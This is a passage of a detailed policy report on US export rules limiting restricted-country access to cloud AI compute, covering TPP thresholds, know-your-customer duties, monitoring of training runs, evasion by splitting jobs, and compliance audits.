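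The limit also ignores how long a rental lasts. Renting 800 H100s for one week would provide about a fiftieth of the computing that 757 H100s could provide in a year, yet only the 800-chip rental would exceed the limit. The limit therefore mainly slows down restricted-country companies that want to train a leading model quickly. It does much less to stop them from running finished models or training smaller ones.

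### Two linked sites and two customers

A provider can easily calculate the number of chips once it knows which rentals to add together. BIS counts access at one data centre or across linked data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the definition of linked data centres as facilities whose physical or digital connections enable them to operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

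Suppose a Japanese operator has sites in Tokyo and Osaka with 2,000 H100s each, and rents out 400 chips at a time. At 15,832 TPP per chip, 400 chips total 6.3 million TPP and 800 total 12.7 million.

| Who rents the chips | If the sites are linked | If the sites are not linked |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company, 400 chips at each site | 12.7 million: licence needed | 6.3 million at each site: below the limit |
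| Two unrelated Chinese companies, one at each site | 12.7 million together, 6.3 million each: unclear | 6.3 million at each site: below the limit |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies, both in Tokyo | Unclear | Unclear |

The limit covers access to or for "companies" from restricted countries, and it could apply to all of them together or to each one separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly resolve this, and advises operators to find a reliable way to measure TPP across their whole customer base. Katten advises tracking the total for each customer group, which would at least count two subsidiaries of the same parent together.

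Both readings make some sense. Two unrelated companies can't easily train one model together, so counting them separately fits the aim of preventing large training runs. But separate counting would let an operator supply 757 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies, or more than 15,000 in total, without a licence, and some of those companies might secretly be working for the same owner. Until BIS settles the question, an operator that wants to be safe has to count all the companies together.

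It is also hard to say when two sites are linked. Nearly every large cloud provider connects its data centres, but a connection that only carries email and billing data would probably not be enough. The case is harder when the operator keeps two sites separate but the customer joins them with its own software to run one job. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to serve restricted-country customers from separate infrastructure. Doing so would make the count clearer, but the operator could no longer move work freely to whichever site had idle chips.

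A company could also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. No provider would exceed the limit or know about the other nine rentals. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for running a finished one.

A small rental may still require a licence under a separate test in an older part of the regulations. BIS now reads section 744.23, which dates from 2023, as requiring a licence when a restricted-country company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. If the Tokyo site had only 500 chips and a Chinese company rented 400 of them (80%), the supplier would have needed a licence on BIS's reading, even though the rental was well below 12 million TPP.

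### The customer's customer

A restricted-country company could pay someone else to train its model instead of renting compute in its own name. In the preamble, BIS therefore extends the words "to or for" to cover customers from outside the restricted countries that train AI models for a restricted-country company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company.

A Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model on a Chinese company's orders is a clear case. The Singaporean company is the data centre's direct customer and passes the headquarters test, but the work is for the Chinese company, and the chips' combined 15.8 million TPP exceeds the limit.

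Providing models could cover far more. A French developer might rent 5,000 H100s to train a chatbot for European users and then license it to one small Chinese company. On a literal reading, the developer is a customer with access to more than 12 million TPP that is providing a model to a restricted-country company. But the Chinese company may account for a tiny part of the work, and the preamble gives no obvious way to decide which chips to count. If BIS applied the wording strictly, many developers would have to choose between foreign data centres and Chinese customers.

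Data centres can learn about such arrangements only from their customers. Katten recommends asking customers what they will use the compute for, including model training, and banning restricted-country use and resale in the contract. The contract should also let the operator audit, suspend and terminate the service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some customers will have to change their terms with their own clients. These terms help an operator act once it has discovered the real user, but it still depends largely on the customer's honesty.

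### When a data centre won't describe its checks

A note to section 744.24 makes it risky for a chip supplier to avoid learning of violations by not asking who a data centre's customers are. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

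The presumption treats an honest data centre that has never checked its customers the same as one that is hiding something. It also gives BIS influence over companies it does not directly regulate. Brazilian law may not require a cloud provider to identify its customers' owners, but a provider that doesn't will have trouble buying chips.

The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people and companies in restricted countries. This is broader than the basic test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) observes that BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. A Chinese company might, for example, sell 60% of a subsidiary to a friendly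 investor in Singapore but keep the right to appoint its directors.

Suppose a supplier has an order for 100 servers from a cloud provider in Japan. It could reasonably ask for:

- the provider's written screening procedures, with evidence that its staff follow them;
- the headquarters, ultimate parent and controlling owners of each large customer;
- the TPP that each restricted-country customer can use, and which of the provider's sites are linked;
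- whether customers resell capacity or train models for somebody else.

If the provider won't name its customers because of privacy law or trade secrets, the supplier has to resolve the red flag before shipping. An independent auditor could inspect the customer records and confirm to the supplier that no restricted-country company exceeds the limit. BIS might not consider that sufficient, so a cautious supplier would apply for a licence or refuse the order.

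This system's weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the buyer. A data centre that earns half its revenue from Chinese customers has a strong reason to describe them as Singaporean. A supplier that files the answers without checking them may be able to show that it asked, but if the answers were implausible, BIS can still find that it was aware of a high probability of a violation.

### Changes after delivery

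A supplier can learn little from its checks about whom the data centre will serve a year later. Section 744.24 therefore also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to a restricted-country company, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that this duty applies to whoever has the equipment, including a company that had no part in the original export.

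For example, a data centre in Japan might buy 2,000 H100s to serve a local bank. If the bank leaves and the operator offers to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, the rental comes to 15.8 million TPP, and the operator has to get a licence before the rental starts. The chip supplier did nothing wrong if it had no sign of this plan when it sold the chips.

Whenever suppliers ship covered goods without a licence, they must notify the recipient that such a change would need BIS's permission and that whoever makes the change must obtain it. According to National Law Review, the notice must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The notice makes it hard for an operator to claim ignorance later.

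Data centres that already served restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule have a separate deadline. If they provide a "significant volume" of compute and wish to continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator could therefore miss the deadline because BIS took too long to decide.

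It is also unclear what the licence would permit, because BIS does not identify which prohibition it would lift, according to WilmerHale. BIS does not expressly define "significant volume" either, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. An operator that misses the deadline and carries on faces "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS may stop it from buying more chips. BIS has not made clear whether the operator's existing rentals would also be violations in themselves.

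### The exception for recommender systems

Many Chinese internet companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. Section 744.24 exempts compute that a data centre supplies for these recommender systems, because BIS does not see them as the same kind of national security threat.

The exception covers only systems that companies designed and use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. For example, a shopping site that picks products with a ranking model qualifies unless the system also writes the product descriptions. The supplier must report to BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made.

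Confirming that the customer keeps to these terms would be difficult. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that can't see its customers' code may not notice the change in use. The traffic between chips might give the provider a hint, since training a large model usually involves much more of it than ranking does, but many recommender systems also need large training runs.

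A more basic problem is in the preamble, where BIS states that the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems. According to Katten, the preamble also states that data centres serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Courts generally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so the exception probably stands, but Katten advises companies to confirm that it is available before they rely on it. Otherwise, an operator serving a large Chinese video company could lose the contract or break the law because of a drafting mistake.

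### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale questions whether this law lets it regulate a foreign company that provides a service from chips it already owns. For more than a decade, BIS had advised that such services were outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to remote access through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. Congress had not passed the bill when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026.

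BIS can reply that section 744.24 controls hardware rather than a service. Export rules have long made permission to ship goods depend on how the recipient will use them, and the regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. The rule also does not restrict most cloud computing, so a provider can still rent ordinary servers to a Chinese company without asking BIS.

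This reply is convincing for new shipments, since nobody doubts that BIS can regulate the export of a chip. It is less convincing for chips that reached a foreign data centre lawfully before the rule existed. For those chips, the licence requirement applies only when the operator provides a service to a new customer, which is very close to what BIS used to say its rules did not cover. The unpassed bill is only weak evidence against BIS, because Congress might want to confirm a power that an agency already has.

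The rule's origins are also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule. A court would still judge it by its text and the statute.

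The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, would remove most of the doubt about future rentals, but it would be less useful for deciding whether operators broke the law in earlier years.

### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

In the preamble, BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. Section 744.23 requires a licence to export chips if they are "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS argues that this phrase has always covered chips that such a company buys through somebody else, and chips in a data centre where the company is the exclusive or main remote user, as well as chips sent to the company as the end user. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

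The wording allows this reading. If an operator builds a data centre to serve one Chinese company and rents every chip to it, it is natural to say the operator bought the chips for that company. An exporter who knew of the plan would have had reason to ask BIS whether it needed a licence.

The critics object that BIS had given the industry little reason to expect this. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting and mocks BIS for discovering a ban that had supposedly been there for years. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 suggested that renting was lawful, and its guidance of May 2025 discussed training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use. If a data centre's main remote user already needed a licence whatever it was training, that guidance was an obvious place to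 say so. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that BIS, in its 2026 clarification of the "for an entity" requirement, also reassured genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if they otherwise followed the rules.

BIS's reading is therefore plausible for a data centre dedicated to one Chinese customer, but weak for one where that customer's share was 51%. The 50% test comes from the 2026 preamble, and an exporter in 2024 could hardly have anticipated it.

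In the meantime, companies have to decide whether to disclose past rentals. An operator that rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could disclose this and perhaps get a lighter penalty, but a court might not consider the rental a violation at all. If the operator stays silent and BIS's reading prevails, the penalty could be much heavier. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before making any disclosure.

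### Nvidia's limits on Chinese customers

Nvidia started restricting its buyers before BIS acted. In July 2026, it more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*).

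According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the FT report rests on five unnamed sources, Nvidia has not confirmed it, and Nvidia's staff apparently gave the instruction only verbally. The limit reportedly applied worldwide, but only to new and future contracts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the limit as a share of revenue rather than of services. The two could differ, since a Chinese customer that pays above the usual price accounts for a larger share of revenue than of chips.

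Nvidia's limit resembles the 50% test that BIS published about two weeks later, but works very differently from the 12 million TPP threshold. A percentage limit prevents data centres from depending mainly on Chinese customers, but allows more Chinese use as they grow. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and comply with Nvidia's limit. If one company rented all 4,900, it would have 77.6 million TPP, more than six times what section 744.24 allows without a licence. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would stay below the TPP threshold but break Nvidia's limit.

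Since the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips have begun refusing to supply smaller AI cloud providers if any of the computing power goes to Chinese clients, according to a CNBC report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. This goes far beyond the rule, which does not restrict smaller rentals. The sellers probably find it easier to ban Chinese customers than to prove that each data centre stays below the limit, especially since a missing answer counts as knowledge. As a result, small Chinese companies that BIS did not mean to exclude lose access.

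Leon also reports, citing the Financial Times, that Nvidia told server makers to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Sellers are looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian cloud providers are offering their capacity to American customers. B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. This fits a sudden loss of Chinese demand, although new supply could also have lowered prices.

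Further restrictions may follow. China's government has threatened countermeasures, and Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose companies to legal action. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has also spoken of possible limits on American companies that operate data centres abroad, but it is unclear what policy he has in mind.

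## Keeping records and watching use after access is granted

Screening identifies a customer at sign-up. Rules on large training runs, and the export limit on how much computing power companies from restricted countries may use at once, also depend on what the customer does afterwards, so a provider needs usage records. It can build most of them from data it already collects to bill customers and keep its machines running.

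### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The main distinction for a regulator is between training a model and running the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, alternating between heavy computation and exchanging results. The load from serving rises and falls with user demand.

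| Signal | What it suggests | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Whether the chips trained, served or stood idle |
| Cluster size | Tens of thousands of chips in one order point to large-scale training | Whether the customer divides them among many small jobs |
| Network layout | Which chips could work together on one job | Whether they actually do |
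| Power draw | A regular cycle across many machines suggests training | The model, its data and its purpose |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, repeating exchanges suggest training | The content of the exchanges |
| Traffic to the internet | Usually little during training, more when a model has many users | Whether an outgoing file contains weights |

Billing data is the hardest of these signals to fake. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can disguise power draw and network traffic, but that doing so makes their workloads substantially less efficient. The difference in power draw between training models and running finished ones is large enough to matter to engineers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training servers peaked together and left only about 3% of the power supply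 to spare, while servers running finished models left about 21%.

A provider can often measure how busy each chip's processor and memory are, though this is harder when the customer rents "bare metal", meaning servers on which it controls all the software. The number format is a weak clue to whether the customer is training a model or serving one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, although some people assume that training needs more precise numbers than serving. None of these signals shows what a model can do or what data it learned from.

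### Estimating the computation in a training run

A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers: the chips, their peak speed, the time in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer uses 4,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

- 4,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second = 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at peak speed.
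- 40% of that is 1.58 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
- 90 days contain 7.78 million seconds, so the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this brings extra duties for the developer. The example is just above that line, but a different utilisation could put it below:

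| Utilisation | Operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 8% below |
| 40% | 1.23 × 10²⁵ | 23% above |
| 50% | 1.54 × 10²⁵ | 54% above |
| 100% (the theoretical ceiling) | 3.08 × 10²⁵ | Three times as much |

The run crosses the EU threshold at 32.5% utilisation. Billing data doesn't show utilisation, so the provider can't tell from that data alone whether the run crossed the threshold.

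The former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, set by the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, is much harder to reach. At 40% utilisation, a customer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach it in 90 days. With 4,000 H100s, it would take two years. Even running at their theoretical peak, the 4,000 chips could not have reached it in 90 days.

Assuming the wrong number format causes a larger error. At the H100's higher 8-bit speed, a customer with the same utilisation would have done about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A record should therefore state the assumed chip speed. For example, Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip, it would take about 38,000.

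The provider can narrow the error by reading the chips' activity counters or by asking the customer for the model's size. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per model parameter for each token, or fragment of text, the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the customer declares those figures, they fit the provider's estimate. If it declares a model a tenth of that size, the provider should ask what the chips did for the rest of the time, although failed runs and experiments may legitimately explain the difference.

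### How well detectors recognise training

Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that earlier classifiers could recognise types of AI workload with about 95% accuracy. They doubted this was accurate enough, because an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 examine the narrower question of whether a machine is training a model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, serving, and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and misclassified about 3% of the other work as training.

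The researchers then tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen before. It caught only 43–87% of the hardest ones, which they had designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs, but the largest machines had only eight, so this is only weak evidence about a cluster of 4,000.

These readings are of little use if the customer can falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. It caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to a model with ordinary serving,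 and the classifier caught 48–88% of that training, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The tests made detection somewhat easier, because every training recording contained a complete update of the model.

A provider with thousands of chips would find it easier to meter the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the rhythm of training, which repeats roughly once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 windows. They therefore combined the evidence from many windows, which kept false alarms to about 0.1% of runs.

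The most effective disguise tested varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in 73% of the windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small test with real training, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result. Some legitimate work, such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, may also have a training-like rhythm.

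Detectors therefore seem to work well on ordinary jobs and fairly well on disguised ones, but none of these studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. The studies also mostly tested conventional training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so a large part of the work looks like serving a model to users.

A provider can avoid some of these problems by checking a job's size first. Seferis and Fist propose three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, one that exceeds one or two counts as possible training, and the provider ignores the rest. They suggest a first threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the former US threshold, because a developer might divide a large run into pieces. The second would be low enough that a leading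 model would take at least three or four years to train below it. For a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, that threshold would be equivalent to about 2,000 to 2,700 H100s.

### A workable record

Most of a usage record can consist of one short entry for each large job. For the 4,000-chip example, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and ultimate parent | An identifier linked to the screening file | Adds up accounts with the same owner |
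| Declared purpose | Training a language model | Gives the provider a claim to check |
| Hardware | 4,000 H100s at one site, with fast links | Shows which chips could work together |
| Time | 90 days, 8.64 million chip-hours | Sets the ceiling on computation |
| Peak use | 4,000 chips at once | Matters for limits on computing speed |
| Estimated operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 40%, ceiling 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Shows the assumption and the error |
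| Outside traffic | Daily totals and main destinations | Helps to find linked jobs |
| Assessment | Training, consistent with the declaration | Records the provider's reasoning |
| Action | None | Lets an auditor review queries and reports |

The provider could keep these entries for five years after the job ends, which is how long US export rules generally require companies to keep transaction records. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would take at most about 18 months to train a leading model, so five years is long enough to connect a series of jobs. The second-by-second measurements take up more space and reveal more about the customer, so the provider could delete them after 90 days unless it still has a question about the job.

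A small compliance team should be able to read the whole record, while billing staff need only the chip-hours. Sales staff and anyone who develops the provider's own AI models should have no access. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. The system should log each time somebody opens a record.

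A provider will report inconsistently unless it fixes the triggers in advance. Reasonable ones include:

- a training run that exceeds a legal reporting threshold on the provider's best estimate;
- a customer whose linked jobs exceed the threshold together;
- a large mismatch between declared and observed use that the customer can't explain;
- use by a restricted-country company above the export limit without a licence.

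If only the high estimate exceeds the threshold, as it would at 30% utilisation, the provider should ask the customer for more information before reporting. In the EU, the model's developer must notify the authorities, so a cloud provider's record would mainly be used to check the developer's report.

### Jobs split across providers

A developer that wants to avoid a threshold can rent from several providers in turn. If it rents 4,000 H100s from three providers for 30 days each and carries the partly trained weights from one to the next, each provider will record about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Each record is well below the EU threshold, but the total is above it.

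If a developer splits a training run among three providers to stay below a compute threshold, a shared registry of large jobs would add the three parts together. The second provider's records could also help without a registry, because they would show the customer uploading a huge file just after downloading one from the first. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting is impractical for the next generation of models, which may need ten times the compute of existing ones. If the threshold is just above the existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. This argument is convincing for models far above a threshold, but a developer could split the training of a model slightly above it among only two or three providers.

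The registry also depends on identity checks. If a customer signs each contract through a different front company, the registry cannot add up the customer's jobs unless those checks found the common owner.

The developer could also use all the providers at once. The separate clusters would then have to exchange updates, which ordinary training does at every step but newer methods do much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, and notes that a developer could lengthen the interval to make the pattern harder to spot. A 100-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 200 gigabytes, so sending a full copy every 38 minutes comes to about 7.6 terabytes a day. A provider would notice that much traffic from a customer who claimed to be working offline, but not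 necessarily from a video company. Records from two providers showing the same transfers at the same times would be much stronger evidence.

Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably detect such splitting if they pooled their records. They did not test their method on real workloads, and they accept that it fails if the separate jobs exchange almost no data, as might happen if a developer trained parts of a model independently and joined them at the end. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the possibility that developers could also spread frontier-scale training over scattered hardware instead of using large data centres. If they own that hardware, no cloud provider will have any record to share.

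### Resale, changed purposes and hidden activity

When customers buy compute through a reseller, the provider cannot tell whether the reseller's account contains one training run or 200 small jobs. The reseller's records can show which, and the provider can check them against its own bill. If the provider supplied 8.64 million chip-hours and the reseller can account for only 7.9 million, the remaining 740,000 either sat idle or went to someone missing from the records. A registry would also reveal a customer who buys from several resellers, but it has to mark which entries are resales to avoid counting the same chips twice.

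A customer may also change how it uses its chips. A company that rented 4,000 H100s to run a chatbot could move its users elsewhere and start training a new model. The provider would see outside traffic fall while the chips became steadily busy and exchanged more data with one another. A second provider's records might show the chatbot's traffic arriving there on the same day. The change may be innocent, since many companies train on spare capacity at night, so the provider should ask for an updated declaration before treating it as a breach.

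Pooling records across providers helps least when a customer disguises its activity at a single provider. Confidential computing hides the customer's code and data, and a customer on bare metal may also be able to falsify the readings from its chips. The provider still knows how many chip-hours the customer used and can measure power and network traffic from outside the server. A shared registry would help only if the customer had described the same project differently to another provider, so a power meter that the customer cannot tamper with would probably be more useful.

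### Responding to a suspicious job

When records and declarations don't match, the provider can ask the customer about it, throttle or suspend its access, terminate the contract, or report to a government. These responses differ greatly in how much harm they do if the provider is wrong.

Querying the customer takes little effort and will resolve most innocent cases. But it also warns a guilty customer, who may delete files or move the weights elsewhere, so the provider should save its records first and, in a serious case, slow large outgoing transfers while it waits for an answer.

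Throttling gives the customer fewer chips or slower connections. It suits a customer who has exceeded an agreed limit, because the provider can bring usage back under the limit without stopping all of the customer's work. But throttling a service with many users may make it fail at busy times.

Suspension makes sense when waiting would be dangerous, for example if a program on the rented chips is attacking other computers. For the 4,000-chip customer, a mistaken suspension would waste $192,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours, an abrupt stop could also destroy up to $24,000 worth of work. The provider can avoid this loss by letting the job save a checkpoint inside the data centre before it stops. If the customer is serving a model instead of training one, its clients, which may include a hospital, lose the service.

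Terminating a customer's access is hard to undo, so the provider should first confirm the breach and give the customer a chance to appeal. After termination, the provider also can no longer see what the customer does. Reporting the customer to a government may be better for that reason, since officials can find out whether it has moved to another provider. But even if the customer keeps its chips, a false report can do lasting damage by leading to an investigation that scares off investors.

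Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, because they expect few customers to be large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues are more worried about accusing an innocent customer. Both positions are reasonable if the provider first responds to an alarm by asking the customer about it. Automatic suspension would require much stronger evidence than any of the detectors can provide.

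### Confidentiality and competition

Usage records can reveal when a developer began a large training run, how big it was and when it ended, even though they contain no code. Rivals would pay for that information, and some of the largest cloud providers are rivals because they develop their own AI models. These providers need to keep their AI teams from seeing the records, but customers have to trust them to do it.

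Like sharing customer lists, sharing usage records between providers may breach competition law. Heim and Egan suggest that information could flow only from companies to the government. They also suggest using private set intersection to find customers who are close to a threshold and rent large amounts of compute elsewhere.

One-way reporting is probably the better of these methods for finding split jobs, because one office can add up all the records and compare their timing. But it also gives the government a detailed view of private research and creates a valuable target for spies. Private set intersection reveals less, but its basic form finds only matching names, so it is little use against front companies. Replacing names with code numbers, as Seferis and Fist propose, would not hide the largest developers. Very few companies can rent 30,000 H100s, so anyone who follows the industry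 could guess which one an entry describes.

The cost of monitoring could drive customers from small providers to the largest cloud companies. As with customer checks, a size threshold would exempt most small providers, because 500 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about two months to reach even 10²⁴ operations. Free classification tools would help the small providers that are not exempt.

The problem is hardest across borders. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's top court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They suggest that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would pass on some of the information. This might work between the United States and Germany, but it would not help with a developer who splits a job between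 American and Chinese providers, since neither government is likely to share its records with the other.

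## Proving compliance through audits and hardware evidence

A compute provider keeps its own customer files, usage records and security logs, so a regulator, chip supplier or developer renting the machines has to decide how far to trust these records. The evidence ranges from a signed promise to a cryptographic report generated by the chip.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | Age when somebody reads it | What it leaves open |
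|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own statement | What the operator will put its name to | Current when signed | Whether it is true |
| Certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body found a working system for managing security | Up to three years, with yearly check-ups | How well a particular control works |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor tested named controls over a past period | Months, sometimes over a year | Controls outside the scope, and anything after the period |
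| Inspection | What was in the building on the day | Days or weeks | What happened before and afterwards |
| Continuous logs | What the systems recorded, minute by minute | Seconds, if the logs leave the site at once | Events that nobody logged |
| Hardware attestation | Which device responded and which software it had loaded | Seconds | Who is using the device, and why |

Evidence further down the table relies less on the operator's honesty but also covers less. An operator can make a statement about anything, including its customers' intentions, whereas an attestation covers one device and its software. A careful buyer therefore needs several kinds of evidence.

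SOC 2 is an audit report on service companies, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report assesses whether a company's controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Readers have to check which services and sites the auditor examined. They also have to check which tests failed, because a company can receive a report that lists several failures.

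Suppose an audit covers the calendar year 2026, and the auditor delivers the report on 1 March 2027. The next report arrives a year later, so a customer who reads the first one on 1 February 2028 is relying on evidence that is between 13 and 25 months old. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this is only the operator's own statement.

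### Who pays the auditor, and which sites the auditor visits

The company under audit normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Professional rules forbid some conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the client, but an auditor who reports too many failures may still lose next year's contract.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which sets out audit steps for the industry group's AI Controls Matrix, covers independence only lightly. It calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and auditors have to determine whether senior management, which may be paying for the audit, oversees its independence. The companion volume, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), is firmer. It states that the people who run a customer's AI systems should not influence the assessment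 of them. It also states that customers should not rely solely on a provider's audits, but a small customer can't send its own auditor into a large provider's data centre.

A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all operators pay into. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they examine. The BIS policy on chip sales to China already takes part of this approach by requiring an independent testing laboratory. However, foreign operators may not want an auditor chosen by the US government to read their customer files.

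An auditor also can't visit every site of a large company. Certification bodies commonly start from the square root of the number of similar sites, so a company with 25 data centres would get five visits. If one of the 25 is badly run, a random choice of five will miss it 80% of the time. If three are badly run, the auditor still has only about a 50% chance of visiting at least one. Choosing sites by risk improves the odds, provided the auditor chooses them. When a company leases its buildings, its SOC 2 report can leave out the landlord's controls, such as guards and doors, and the reader then needs a separate report on the landlord to learn about them.

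### An audit of one control

Control AIS-08 of the AI Controls Matrix requires a provider to secure its application programming interfaces (APIs) and review them at least annually. Customers' software orders machines through these interfaces, so someone who steals a customer's access key can rent chips in the name of a company that has passed every check. The control therefore matters for customer screening as well as security.

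Suppose a provider claims that access keys expire after 90 days, that new accounts can order no more than 64 chips, and that its system blocks abnormal bursts of requests. Following the five steps that the Cloud Security Alliance sets out for AIS-08, the auditor:

1. reads the access rules and confirms that a key meant for viewing bills can't order chips;
2. compares the security instructions published for customers with how the system behaves;
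3. sends thousands of requests from a test account and confirms that the system slows it down;
4. opens a new account and finds encrypted connections, automatic key expiry and the 64-chip limit all switched on;
5. reads the record of the last annual review and the notices that customers received after changes.

The provider passes all five tests. The auditor then picks 40 of the 12,000 active keys at random and finds three that are more than 90 days old. The provider issued all three before it introduced automatic expiry, so the test with a new account could not have detected them. The auditor reports the rule, the three keys that broke it, the cause, and the risk that a former employee of a customer could still order chips.

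Three out-of-date keys in a sample of 40 is 7.5%, but with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, or roughly 200 to 2,400 keys. Even if the auditor had found none, up to 7% of all keys could still have been out of date, at the usual 95% confidence. One database query can list the age of every key, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them. Sampling is better kept for evidence that a person has to read, such as customer files.

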